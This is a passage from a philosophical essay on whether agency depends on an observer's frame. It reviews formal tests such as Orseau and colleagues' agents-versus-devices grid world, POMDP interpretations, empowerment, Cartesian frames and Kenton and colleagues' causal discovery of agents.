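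The drawback of this mild realism is that there may be no single right answer about what somebody believes. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs to Ella. Each predicts her well in the long run and treats his failed predictions as noise. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Brown predicted that correctly, but Jones may have been right just as often in other cases. Dennett holds that in such a case no deeper fact makes one attribution correct, and the choice between the patterns is up to the observer.

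Nobody's interests affect whether a shorter description exists, but the description an observer should use depends on what she can perceive, how quickly she has to decide and how serious an error would be for her. Her choice is therefore observer-relative, though she can have good reasons for it.

### Agents and devices in a grid world

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison of stances into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and returns outputs. A *device* description gives the output directly as a function of what has happened so far. An *agent* description gives a goal, and we derive the output by working out how best to achieve it.

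A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since a desire to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words, while describing it as a device takes a huge list of unexplained numbers. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the target".

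In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that we may speak of thoughts and wants only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. This condition would exclude the thermostat, because all of its responses already have the same mechanical explanation. The husband's detours would meet it, since a closed road and a closed shop have different physical effects on him but the same plan explains his response to both.

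For the calculation, let $x$ be the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of outputs. Orseau and colleagues form one weighted average over devices $d$ and another over goals $u$:

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Here $d(y\mid x)$ is the probability that device $d$ would produce these outputs, and $\pi_u(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a nearly rational agent with goal $u$ would. The weights in each average add up to 1 and express how plausible each description was beforehand. If the observer starts with even odds between agent and device, Bayes' rule gives

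$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}.$$

A nearly rational agent chooses a best action except for random errors, which occur with some probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The observer does not know $\varepsilon$, so the calculation averages over all its values. If there are four possible moves at each step and only one is best, ten best moves in a row have probability $1/11$, while a particular sequence with one error has probability $1/330$. Errors therefore count against describing the system as an agent, but they don't rule it out.

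In the test world, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a small maze with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move can depend only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of square, there are 24 possible situations, and so $4^{24}$ (about 280 trillion) deterministic devices. The agent mixture contains only four goals, one for each balloon.

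The results are negative log-likelihoods, $-\ln M_d$ and $-\ln M_g$, so a lower number means a better description. The odds are $e$ raised to the difference between the two. For the straight run, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are $e^{6.85}$, or about 940 to 1.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 300 million to 1 for device |
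| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The posterior that Orseau and colleagues report for the wall-following run does not match these likelihoods and implies odds of only about 30 million to 1. The device description is far more probable either way.

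We can also compare these results with Dennett's dots. Dividing a description's negative log-likelihood by $\ln 2$ gives the number of bits needed to send the moves with a code based on that description. Listing the moves one by one takes two bits each, so 25 steps take 50 bits. For the circling triangle, the device mixture needs 26 bits and the agent mixture needs 54, so only the device description captures a pattern. The roundabout trip takes 132 bits to list, 121 as a device and 104 as an agent. Both descriptions capture a real pattern here, but the agent description is shorter.

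The random moves take 200 bits to list, 204 to describe as a device's and 208 to describe as an agent's, so neither description compresses them. By Dennett's standard, there is no pattern to find from either stance. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it compares only these two kinds of description and leaves out the possibility that both are useless.

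### The same moves, two verdicts

In a further run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49. The agent mixture scores 92.14 if each agent must keep a single goal, so the odds favor the device description by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to change goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. For the same moves, the agent mixture now scores 30.30, and the odds favor the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

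Orseau and colleagues accept that whether something is an agent is relative to the observer, depending on what she already knows and how efficiently she can apply each stance. But the observer in this example is more like a detective who has overlooked a suspect than someone measuring a passenger's speed. If she considered all three hypotheses, she would prefer the hypothesis of an agent that can switch goals, because it predicts the moves best.

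The method also depends on a division between agent and environment that it does not test. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so the observer never has to ask whether the candidate is the triangle, the triangle and the maze together, or something else. A person can also steer the triangle in this experiment. If she steers it straight to a balloon, the calculation gives odds of 940 to 1 in favor of an agent, but it cannot show whether the goal belongs to the triangle or to her.

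### Solving a decision problem consistently

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, suppose we already know how a system works inside. They ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices, and do not compare predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent's actions affect a hidden state. The agent receives signals that carry some information about that state, and it earns rewards.

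Suppose the system is in internal state $m$, produces the output $\omega(m)$, receives the input $i$ and moves to state $m'$. An interpretation assigns to each internal state a belief $\psi(m)$, which gives a probability for each hidden state. It has to meet two conditions:

$$\psi(m')=\text{Bayes}\big(\psi(m),\omega(m),i\big),\qquad \omega(m)=\pi^*\big(\psi(m)\big)$$

The first requires the new belief to be the one Bayes' rule gives, and the second requires the output to be the best action for the current belief.

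Biehl and Virgo construct an example from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. In state 0 it outputs "1", and if it then receives the input "1" it moves to state 0.25. We can interpret the number as the probability that the machine assigns to the first of two hidden states. At 0, it is sure that the second is the actual one. According to the attributed problem, its action makes the two hidden states equally likely at the next step, and the signal "1" has a probability of 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Bayes' rule then gives

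$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.6}=0.25,$$

which is the state that the machine moves to.

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the system together with such an interpretation, so the same machine with another interpretation would be a different agent. The attributed beliefs have to be consistent but need not be correct, since the hidden states and rewards exist only in the interpretation. But the definition requires exact updating and optimal action, so an organism that made even small errors would not meet it. Like Orseau and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo assume that somebody has already identified the candidate system. They acknowledge that a general answer would also need an account of individuals or boundaries.

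### A goal for every behaviour

It is very easy to find a goal that fits a system's behavior. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume we know how a system would respond to every sequence of inputs but nothing about its insides. To interpret the system as an agent, we imagine an environment with a success signal that the system cannot see. The system counts as rational if it maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once. The imagined environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to achieve.

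Every system has at least one such interpretation. If success never occurs in the imagined environment, every behaviour is optimal, just as it is when the reward is always zero. A stricter test requires the behaviour to be *uniquely* optimal, so that anything else the system could have done would have been worse. McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic behaviours, and only those, meet this test under some interpretation.

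For the proof, which McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, we can take a thermostat. Imagine an environment that sends it random readings and gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step, for as long as it does exactly what this thermostat in fact does. After the first deviation, success never occurs again. The thermostat is certain to succeed eventually, because the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks towards zero. Now take another device that differs from it only at the third step, and only if the first two readings were "warm" and "cold". If the two readings are equally likely, this device never succeeds with probability

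$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\left(\tfrac14\right)^3=\tfrac1{256}.$$

Its chance of success is therefore 255/256 rather than 1. Any other deviation lowers the chance of success for the same reason. A behaviour that involves chance can never be uniquely optimal, because its probability of success is the average of those of the behaviours it mixes, and at least one of them must do as well or better.

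On this interpretation, the thermostat believes that it can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would ever usefully explain a real agent. But they present the result as a challenge to tests like the one in the grid world, because it means that being optimal for some goal doesn't make a system's behaviour distinctive. The result resembles the argument in the philosophy of computing that a rock can count as running any program.

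McGregor and colleagues also prove that a system which is optimal under one interpretation will be optimal at the next step under an updated version of it, so requiring beliefs to change sensibly over time does not exclude the contrived interpretations. The update is Bayes' rule with the extra assumption that success has not yet occurred. Suppose a system's first step brings success and leads to place X with probability 0.9, and otherwise brings failure and leads to place Y. The system cannot tell the places apart. From then on, it needs action A to succeed in X and action B to succeed in Y. It should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and further successes do not count. It therefore behaves as if it were certain to be in Y, even though someone with the same information would think X nine times as likely.

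A similar trick works for Biehl and Virgo's definition, at least for deterministic machines, though it is not in their paper. If the hidden state is a copy of the machine's internal state, and the reward is 1 for the output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other, then the machine's beliefs are always correct and its outputs are always optimal.

### Simplicity and the planner

An obvious reply is that these interpretations are too complicated. The thermostat's imagined environment has to contain a full copy of the thermostat's behaviour, so describing it takes about as long as describing the behaviour directly. By Dennett's standard, we gain nothing from the interpretation. If we weight each goal by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, as AIXI does with its hypotheses, a long contrived goal will have little effect on the result. The theorem therefore shows that a test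 like Orseau and colleagues' needs assumptions about which goals are plausible, but it does not refute the test.

Simplicity can provide only some of those assumptions, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which Abel and colleagues cite on Occam's razor. They model behaviour $\pi$ as the output of a planner $p$ applied to a reward function $R$, so that $\pi=p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$, and so cannot tell whether someone who loses every game of chess is a poor player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose.

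Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces something, and take any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, however sensible. Running the planner on the reward function produces $\pi$, so $K(\pi)$ is at most $K(p,R)$ plus a constant. And once we have $\pi$, it takes only a few more bits to write a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores its reward function and always produces $\pi$. We can combine this planner with a reward of zero. Therefore

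$$K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(\pi)+c_2\ \le\ K(p,R)+c_1+c_2.$$

So an interpretation in which the person has no goals is never more than a fixed number of bits longer than the best one. The same is true of a perfect planner paired with a reward for doing exactly $\pi$, and of a planner that always does the worst possible thing, paired with a penalty for doing exactly $\pi$. We therefore cannot rely on a preference for the simplest explanation to determine whether a person has no goals, achieves all of them or fails at every one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions, which we cannot get from observing behaviour.

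Orseau and colleagues make such an assumption when they fix the planner in advance as rational apart from random errors. Dennett does too, because the intentional stance treats the system as rational from the start. This seems to me a reasonable, common-sense assumption about most people, but it doesn't follow from simplicity.

### Counting the cost of computation

Simplicity also has trouble separating agents from devices. In the grid world, no device is complex enough to plan. If we allow every possible program as a device, some of them will contain a planner, and Orseau and colleagues point out that a device can then imitate any agent at a fixed extra cost. If the planner takes $c$ bits, we get

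$$M_d(y\mid x)\ \ge\ 2^{-c}M_g(y\mid x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)}\ \le\ 2^{c}.$$

The odds that a system is an agent can never rise above $2^c$, however long we observe it. The value of $c$ also depends on the programming language we use to measure length. A thermostat's two descriptions are both very short, so the choice of language could determine whether we count it as an agent.

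One response is to count computing time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* gives a program less weight the longer it takes to run. A device that contains a planner then loses weight for the time it spends planning, which greatly weakens the limit on the odds. But Orseau and colleagues recognize that this creates the opposite problem. Their agent descriptions lose no weight for planning, because the calculation of the best actions is not counted against them. If every device can also be described as an agent, everything may start to look like one. They suggest compensating by, for example, giving a goal the weight $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, but they do not argue that doubling the penalty is the right correction.

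Counting the computing time of both descriptions would be fairer, but we would still have to decide whose time counts. For the chess player in the Game of Life, the rule of physics is only a few sentences long and never fails, so the intentional stance is attractive mainly because it saves calculation. It saves a lot for a person who knows chess, less for one who has to learn the game first, and nothing for a Martian who can calculate anything instantly. Counting time therefore gives limited observers a good reason to treat some systems as agents, but it also makes the result depend on the observer's abilities.

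McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in *bounded rationality*, where we judge a system only against others with the same limits. They illustrate this with an absent-minded driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether she has passed any. If she turns off at each exit with probability $q$, she succeeds with probability $(1-q)q$, which reaches its maximum of $1/4$ at $q=1/2$. The uniquely optimal driver without memory therefore in effect tosses a coin at each exit. Behaviour that looks irrational can thus make sense once we account for limits on memory.

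But limiting the competition does not rule out contrived goals. If a thermostat does better than every other possible system in its imagined environment, it also does better than any subset of them. We would have to limit the attributed goals and beliefs too, perhaps to ones that the system could store and use. A thermostat presumably could not store a model of a world where one wrong move makes success impossible. However, we would have to look inside the thermostat to confirm this, and the intentional stance was supposed to make that unnecessary.

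## Control, observation and causal influence as tests

We can ask what a system changes instead of which goals fit its behaviour. On this view, a good division between agent and environment puts something on the agent's side that affects the rest of the world, and we can check this by calculation or experiment.

### The limit of absolute control

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The agent's boundary therefore usually lies inside the body. A robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The reward computation may also take place inside the body, but Sutton and Barto put it outside the agent because it defines the task, which the agent could otherwise complete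 just by setting its own reward.

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* describes the boundary between agent and environment as "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

In an exercise in the same chapter, Sutton and Barto ask where to draw the line between agent and environment for a driver. Her actions could be what she does with the pedals and steering wheel, the turning force of the tyres on the road, her muscle twitches, or her choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, or whether the choice is free.

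Any of the four levels satisfies their rule if we count only the choice itself as the action and treat its results as part of the environment. The rule therefore gives no reason to prefer the muscles, or anything further in, to the other levels. A driver who decides to go to work may find the road closed, her tyres may spin on ice, and her foot may slip off the brake, but each of these failures comes after the action. She has complete control over choosing to go to work, just as she has over sending a signal to her leg. The rule does exclude some divisions, such as one that treats the car's position as her action although ice can also change it.

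Sutton and Barto seem to accept this. They say the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that choosing the states, actions and rewards determines where it is. For example, if a robot arm has to learn fast, smooth movements, the agent needs to set the motor voltages directly. An agent that runs a vat of bacteria can set target temperatures and stirring rates, and leave the heating elements to simpler controllers.

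The boundary between agent and environment may move even when the purpose is fixed. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. A learner driver, for example, may at first treat the car's position in its lane as something to watch and correct. Once she can hold it reliably, she can treat "move to the left lane" as a single action when planning a route. This makes control harder to distinguish from knowledge, because she gains control by learning, without any change to the car.

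Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes a boundary that moves when other agents learn, even if the agent learns nothing. When several agents play a game with fixed rules, the same action by one player starts to have different results as the others learn. It might be more exact to say that the environment's behaviour changes, since the other players remain part of the environment throughout.

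### Measuring control in bits

Absolute control is a demanding standard, so it would be useful to measure control that falls short of it. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, defines it as the capacity of a channel from an agent's actions to a later state of the world. Channel capacity comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where it is the largest amount of information that a sender can reliably get through a noisy line each time she uses it. Here the message is a sequence of actions $\alpha$, and what arrives is some later feature of the world, $Y$:

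$$\mathrm{Emp}(s_0)=\max_{p(\alpha)} I(\alpha;Y),\qquad I(\alpha;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid\alpha)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, so $I$ is how much knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about $Y$. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including at random, because empowerment concerns what an agent could do.

When each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A system with only one possible action has an empowerment of 0, even if it moves. Someone who can take an umbrella or leave it has 1 bit of control over whether she has one. A walker on a long line who can step left, step right or stay can reach three places in one move and five in two, so her empowerment is 1.58 bits for one move and 2.32 bits for two.

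Chance reduces these numbers. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares that can set off to the left or to the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and on the other side otherwise. Its empowerment over its position is

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\approx 0.19\text{ bits}.$$

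At $p=0.5$ this falls to 0, because the mouse's choice makes no difference. At $p=0$ it is a full bit, because a mouse that always slips the wrong way can reach either side by aiming for the other.

The result also depends on what we choose as $Y$. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, the mouse gets it with probability 0.7 if it sets off right and 0.3 if it sets off left, so its empowerment over whether it gets the cheese is only about 0.12 bits.

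Empowerment is a less strict test than control in a Cartesian frame, where any possibility of a meteor strike meant that the umbrella's owner controlled nothing. If the meteor strikes with probability $\varepsilon$, her empowerment over the umbrella is $1-\varepsilon$ bits, so a one-in-a-million risk reduces it by a millionth of a bit. But this calculation requires probabilities, which a Cartesian frame does not contain.

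Tsiokos warns that empowerment is easy to fake. In a version of his example, a timer switches a street lamp on and off while a man beside it presses a button that does nothing. If pressing the button is the action, his empowerment over the lamp is 0. If we mistakenly treat the timer's setting as his action, it is 1 bit. Tsiokos calls the second model incorrect because nobody in the example can choose the timer's setting. That is surely right, but it relies on already knowing what the agent can choose, since picking the model with the higher empowerment would give us the wrong one.

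### Why more control is not always better

The street lamp shows the danger of choosing the division that gives the agent the most empowerment. The easiest way to increase empowerment is to move things from the environment into the agent. At the extreme, the agent is the whole world, so it controls every fact but has nothing left to observe. Choosing the division that gives the agent the most observation leads to the opposite extreme, an agent with only one option, which observes everything but controls nothing.

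No fact can be both controllable and observable when the environment has at least one option, so we might look for the best combination of control and observation. With four possible worlds (umbrella or no umbrella, rain or sun), we can measure control by the agent's empowerment over which world is actual, and observation by the logarithm of the number of alternatives the agent can tell apart and respond to.

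| Agent | Control | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| A person who sees the weather first | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A person who does not see the weather | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A bystander | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Adding the two numbers ranks the person who sees the weather above the one who does not, but both extremes score as high as she does. Multiplying them gives her the only score above 0, but it also gives higher scores to agents that control and observe equal amounts. With sixteen worlds, an agent that controls 2 bits and observes 2 would score higher than one that controls 1 and observes 3, and it is hard to see why agents should be balanced in this way.

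### Renaming the worlds

A more general problem affects every test of this kind. None of the authors discussed here makes the argument for it, but the argument needs only Garrabrant's definition of a frame.

Take two frames over the same set of worlds, in each of which every world results from exactly one pair of options. Suppose they also have the same number of agent options and the same number of environment options. We can match each agent option $a$ of the first frame with an agent option $a'$ of the second, and each environment option $e$ with an environment option $e'$, in any order we like. Now rename the worlds by the rule

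$$\sigma(a\cdot e)=a'\star e',$$

where the dot gives the results in the first frame and the star gives them in the second. Every world is $a\cdot e$ for exactly one pair, so every world gets exactly one new name, and no two worlds get the same one. The renaming turns the first frame into the second. A test that looks only at the pattern of options, and not at what the worlds are like, must therefore give both frames the same score.

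For example, the agent in $C_1$ sets whether there is an umbrella, while the agent in $C_M$ sets whether the umbrella matches the weather. If we swap the names of the two sunny worlds, $C_1$ becomes $C_M$. In the same way, all 36 billion frames with four options on each side differ only in the names of their worlds. Each frame also differs only in these names from its dual, in which agent and environment are swapped, so such a test cannot even be used to tell which side is the agent.

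To rank these frames, we need a basis for treating some worlds differently from others, such as their probabilities. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the person takes her umbrella on 30% of days whatever the weather. Whether she takes the umbrella is then independent of the weather, but whether her choice matches the weather is not, because it matches on 30% of rainy days and 70% of sunny ones. If we require the agent's choice to be independent of the environment's, only $C_1$ and its dual remain out of the six 2-by-2 frames.

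Now suppose she looks out of the window first, and her umbrella choice matches the weather nine times out of ten, in rain or sun. The match is now independent of the weather and the umbrella is not, so the same requirement selects $C_M$ and its dual. This is reasonable, since she now aims for a match. But independence is symmetric, so we can never use it to tell whether the person or the weather is the agent.

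We can also break the tie by choosing a level of description, but the result then depends on that choice. If we record only whether there is an umbrella, the agent in $C_1$ determines everything we record and the agent in $C_M$ determines none of it.

A third possibility is to look at dynamics, that is, at how each part of the world responds when another part changes.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

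Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does qualify, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

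The mouse passes this test. When the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse does best by setting off to the right. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, setting off to the left gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.7, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it set off toward.

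To state this precisely, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a second variable, its *mechanism*, which specifies how the first depends on its causes. The mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. Moving the mouse to the left by hand changes an ordinary variable, its position, in one trial. Changing the ice's slipperiness for hundreds of trials changes a mechanism and gives the mouse time to adjust its rule.

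Two further experiments identify the mouse's goal. In the first, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. In the second, she makes the mouse's position independent of its move. The mouse then stops adjusting to the location of the cheese as well, so it had been adjusting because of the effects of its move. From such results, an algorithm labels the move as a decision and getting the cheese as a *utility*, something the agent values for its own sake.

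Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm identifies all decisions and utilities correctly under certain assumptions. One is that agents always respond optimally to a change in mechanisms, which real mice will not always do. Another is that no two agents have the same utility. If a robot and the person it helps have the same utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct in future work, but some people might accept describing a football team's defenders as a single agent.

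This approach can distinguish the person in $C_1$ from the weather, which the pattern of options cannot do. If all umbrellas began to leak, their owners would stop carrying them, but the rain would fall as before.

It also avoids two difficulties that Kenton and colleagues see in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. First, a system that makes a single choice between two options is so easy to describe that attributing a goal to it cannot shorten the description. Second, a method that considers only what a system actually does may classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to behave like one.

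By this definition, whether a thermostat is part of an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the program no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do, but training under those changes would have produced a different program. Similarly, a bacterium with an inherited way of steering might count as an agent only when considered together with the evolution of its species, though Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case.

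### When the agent disappears

The result of the test can depend on which variables somebody has chosen to include. Suppose a researcher records only which way the mouse sets off and whether a lamp is on, and the lamp comes on whenever the mouse sets off to the right. However she rewires the lamp, the mouse will still run to the right. Nothing she can change within her model affects the mouse's rule, so the algorithm finds no decision and no agent.

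The lamp example is not in *Discovering Agents*, but this result follows from a condition stated there. The algorithm can find a decision only if the model includes the utility or a variable through which the decision affects the utility. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent". Abel and colleagues quote the 2023 journal version, which describes discovering an agent as "relative to a frame – a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".

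The lamp case is not very strong evidence that agency itself is frame-relative. It leaves out the cheese, just as the model of the falling wall leaves out the wrecking ball. When the cheese is added, the model contains an agent again.

Kenton and colleagues offer stronger examples. In one, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the utility is having a particular kind of thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable, and although they differ in what the agent decides and what it wants, they all contain an agent.

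The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model contains two agents, because the critic adapts to make its predictions correct and the actor adapts to act on the critic's predictions. A coarser model leaves out the predictions and contains one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues call both models accurate.

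The thermostat is the best candidate for a case where people could disagree about whether there is an agent at all, since it fails the test on its own and passes when the system includes its designers. But someone could reply that these are two different systems and that the test classifies both correctly.

Kenton and colleagues require clear ways to measure and change each variable, and no value of one variable may rule out a value of another. This excludes a model with separate variables for the umbrella, the weather and whether the two match, because any two of them determine the third, but it allows a model with only the weather and the match. They also advise choosing variables for things we are concerned with, so the choice depends partly on the observer.

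### Finding entities in a history

Biehl starts with a complete history of a small artificial world, rather than starting with a system and asking what it controls. He first asks which patterns in that history belong together, and then what they do. He considers the usual agent–environment loop too restrictive for this because it assigns a fixed set of variables to the agent. In the Game of Life, for example, a glider consists of different squares at different times, and it exists in only some possible histories.

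To test whether a pattern $x$ meets his criterion, that its parts make one another more probable, we cut it up in every possible way, compare the probability of the whole with the product of the probabilities of the parts, and keep the lowest result:

$$\iota(x)=\min_{\pi}\ \log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of cutting the pattern up and $x_b$ is one of the resulting parts. Biehl calls this score *complete local integration*, and a pattern with a positive score is an entity.

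One of his simplest worlds consists of two independent bits that never change. If all starting values are equally likely, the pattern "the first bit is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has probability $1/2$. Each half of it also has probability $1/2$, so the score is $\log_2(0.5/0.25)=1$. The pattern "the first bit is 1 now and the second is 1 at the next step" has probability $1/4$, which is the product of its halves' probabilities, so it scores 0. A pattern that covers both bits at both times also scores 0 when we cut it between the bits. By this criterion, the two bits are therefore separate entities.

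Since Biehl's patterns extend through time, he does not have to match the structures at one moment with those at the next, which is difficult when two gliders collide. He sees the same weakness in a well-known proposal by Karl Friston, which looks for a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make inside and outside statistically independent. Biehl's measure requires a great deal of computation, and he thinks it is not feasible for large systems without substantial approximations.

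He then defines actions and perceptions for any set of entities but leaves out goals, so his test for agency is incomplete. His method also depends on which variables describe the world. We could describe the world of two constant bits by the first bit and whether the two bits are equal. These variables are also constant and independent, so the criterion would again find two entities, but one would be the persisting equality. Searching through histories therefore does not remove the problem of the heater, the window and whether they match.

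### Viability, stability and empowerment together

Tsiokos's theory, which he calls Six Birds after its six basic ingredients, requires an agent to meet three conditions, one of which is control. He tests the theory in a simulated world where a system moves around a ring. One of the system's internal parts can break, and the system may be able to spend a limited budget on repairing it.

- *Viability*: there are states from which it can always stay safe. To find them, we start with all the safe states and remove any state where no affordable action is certain to lead to another state on the list. We repeat this until nothing more drops out.
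- *Stability*: a coarse description of the system, which ignores whether the part is broken, has to behave like a description of a lasting object. Let $E(x)$ be the coarse state that the system is most likely to be in some steps after it was in $x$. The condition is that $E(E(x))=E(x)$ for all or nearly all coarse states.
- *Empowerment*: the system's affordable actions have to make some difference to its position on the ring.

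In the simulations, one condition can change while others stay the same. With repairs, all the coarse states are stable after two steps, and without them none are. If actions use up resources and repairs are impossible, no states are viable. Tsiokos also compares a world where the effect of a move depends on an internal clock with one where it does not. Viability and stability are the same in both worlds, and so is the typical empowerment for a single move, at 1.05 bits. For two moves, typical empowerment is 1.66 bits with the clock and 1.12 without, because the order of the moves matters more when the clock affects them.

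Requiring an agent to have some empowerment over its environment also excludes both extreme ways of dividing the world. A bystander has no choice to make, and an agent that includes the whole world has no environment to affect.

The viability condition is so strict that, as Tsiokos points out, no state is viable if every action carries some risk, however small, of an unsafe outcome. Read literally, the condition would exclude every mortal organism. Tsiokos presents his results as facts about a small simulation and makes no claims about real organisms or their goals.

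Tsiokos states the choices that his definition depends on. The investigator must decide what counts as the outside, which coarse description to use, how many steps to allow for measuring empowerment and how many for stability, and how the system behaves during the stability test. He argues that these choices do not make the result arbitrary, because they are part of specifying the level at which the agent exists. He compares two systems only when the choices are the same for both.

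The number of steps used in the test can determine whether there is an agent at all. In the ring world, the coarse description includes a clock with two phases. After an odd number of steps the clock has always changed phase, so the stability condition fails whether or not the system repairs itself. Tsiokos therefore uses two steps. This choice is sensible, and he explains it, but an investigator who used one step would find no agent in the same simulation.

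## Whether dependence on a frame makes agency arbitrary

Most of the accounts above require somebody to choose a boundary, a set of variables or a level of detail before anyone can say whether a system is an agent. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, while Tsiokos thinks they only specify which agent we are asking about. Part of the disagreement may arise because the word "relative" covers several kinds of dependence.

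### Velocity, weeds and labels

Suppose a passenger walks forward through a train travelling at 30 metres per second. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Neither number is a matter of opinion, and adding the train's velocity to the first gives the second. If agency works like velocity, it depends on the frame, and someone who knows how two ways of dividing the world into agent and environment are related can work out what is true in one from what is true in the other.

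Control in a Cartesian frame is like this. Anyone who has the table for $C_1$ can regroup its four worlds to get $C_M$ and work out what the agent there controls. If two people get different results, at least one has made a mistake. It is less clear that reference frames in Abel and colleagues' sense have conversion rules, since these frames also include a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

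Being a weed is relative in a different way, because it depends on what people want. A dandelion is a weed on a lawn but a crop on a farm that sells salad leaves, and if there were no people, dandelions would not be weeds at all. A gardener still cannot make just anything a weed, since it has to be a plant that gets in her way. If agency works like this, a competitor who has to predict a firm's prices may be right to treat the firm as an agent, while a plumber mending its pipes has no reason to, and neither is mistaken about the firm.

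Some labels don't depend on any feature of what they are applied to. In a game of tag, for example, any player can be "it", whatever that player is like. If "agent" were a label of this kind, it would be arbitrary in the strongest sense. The best argument that "agent" is such a label comes from the philosophy of computation.

### A rock that computes

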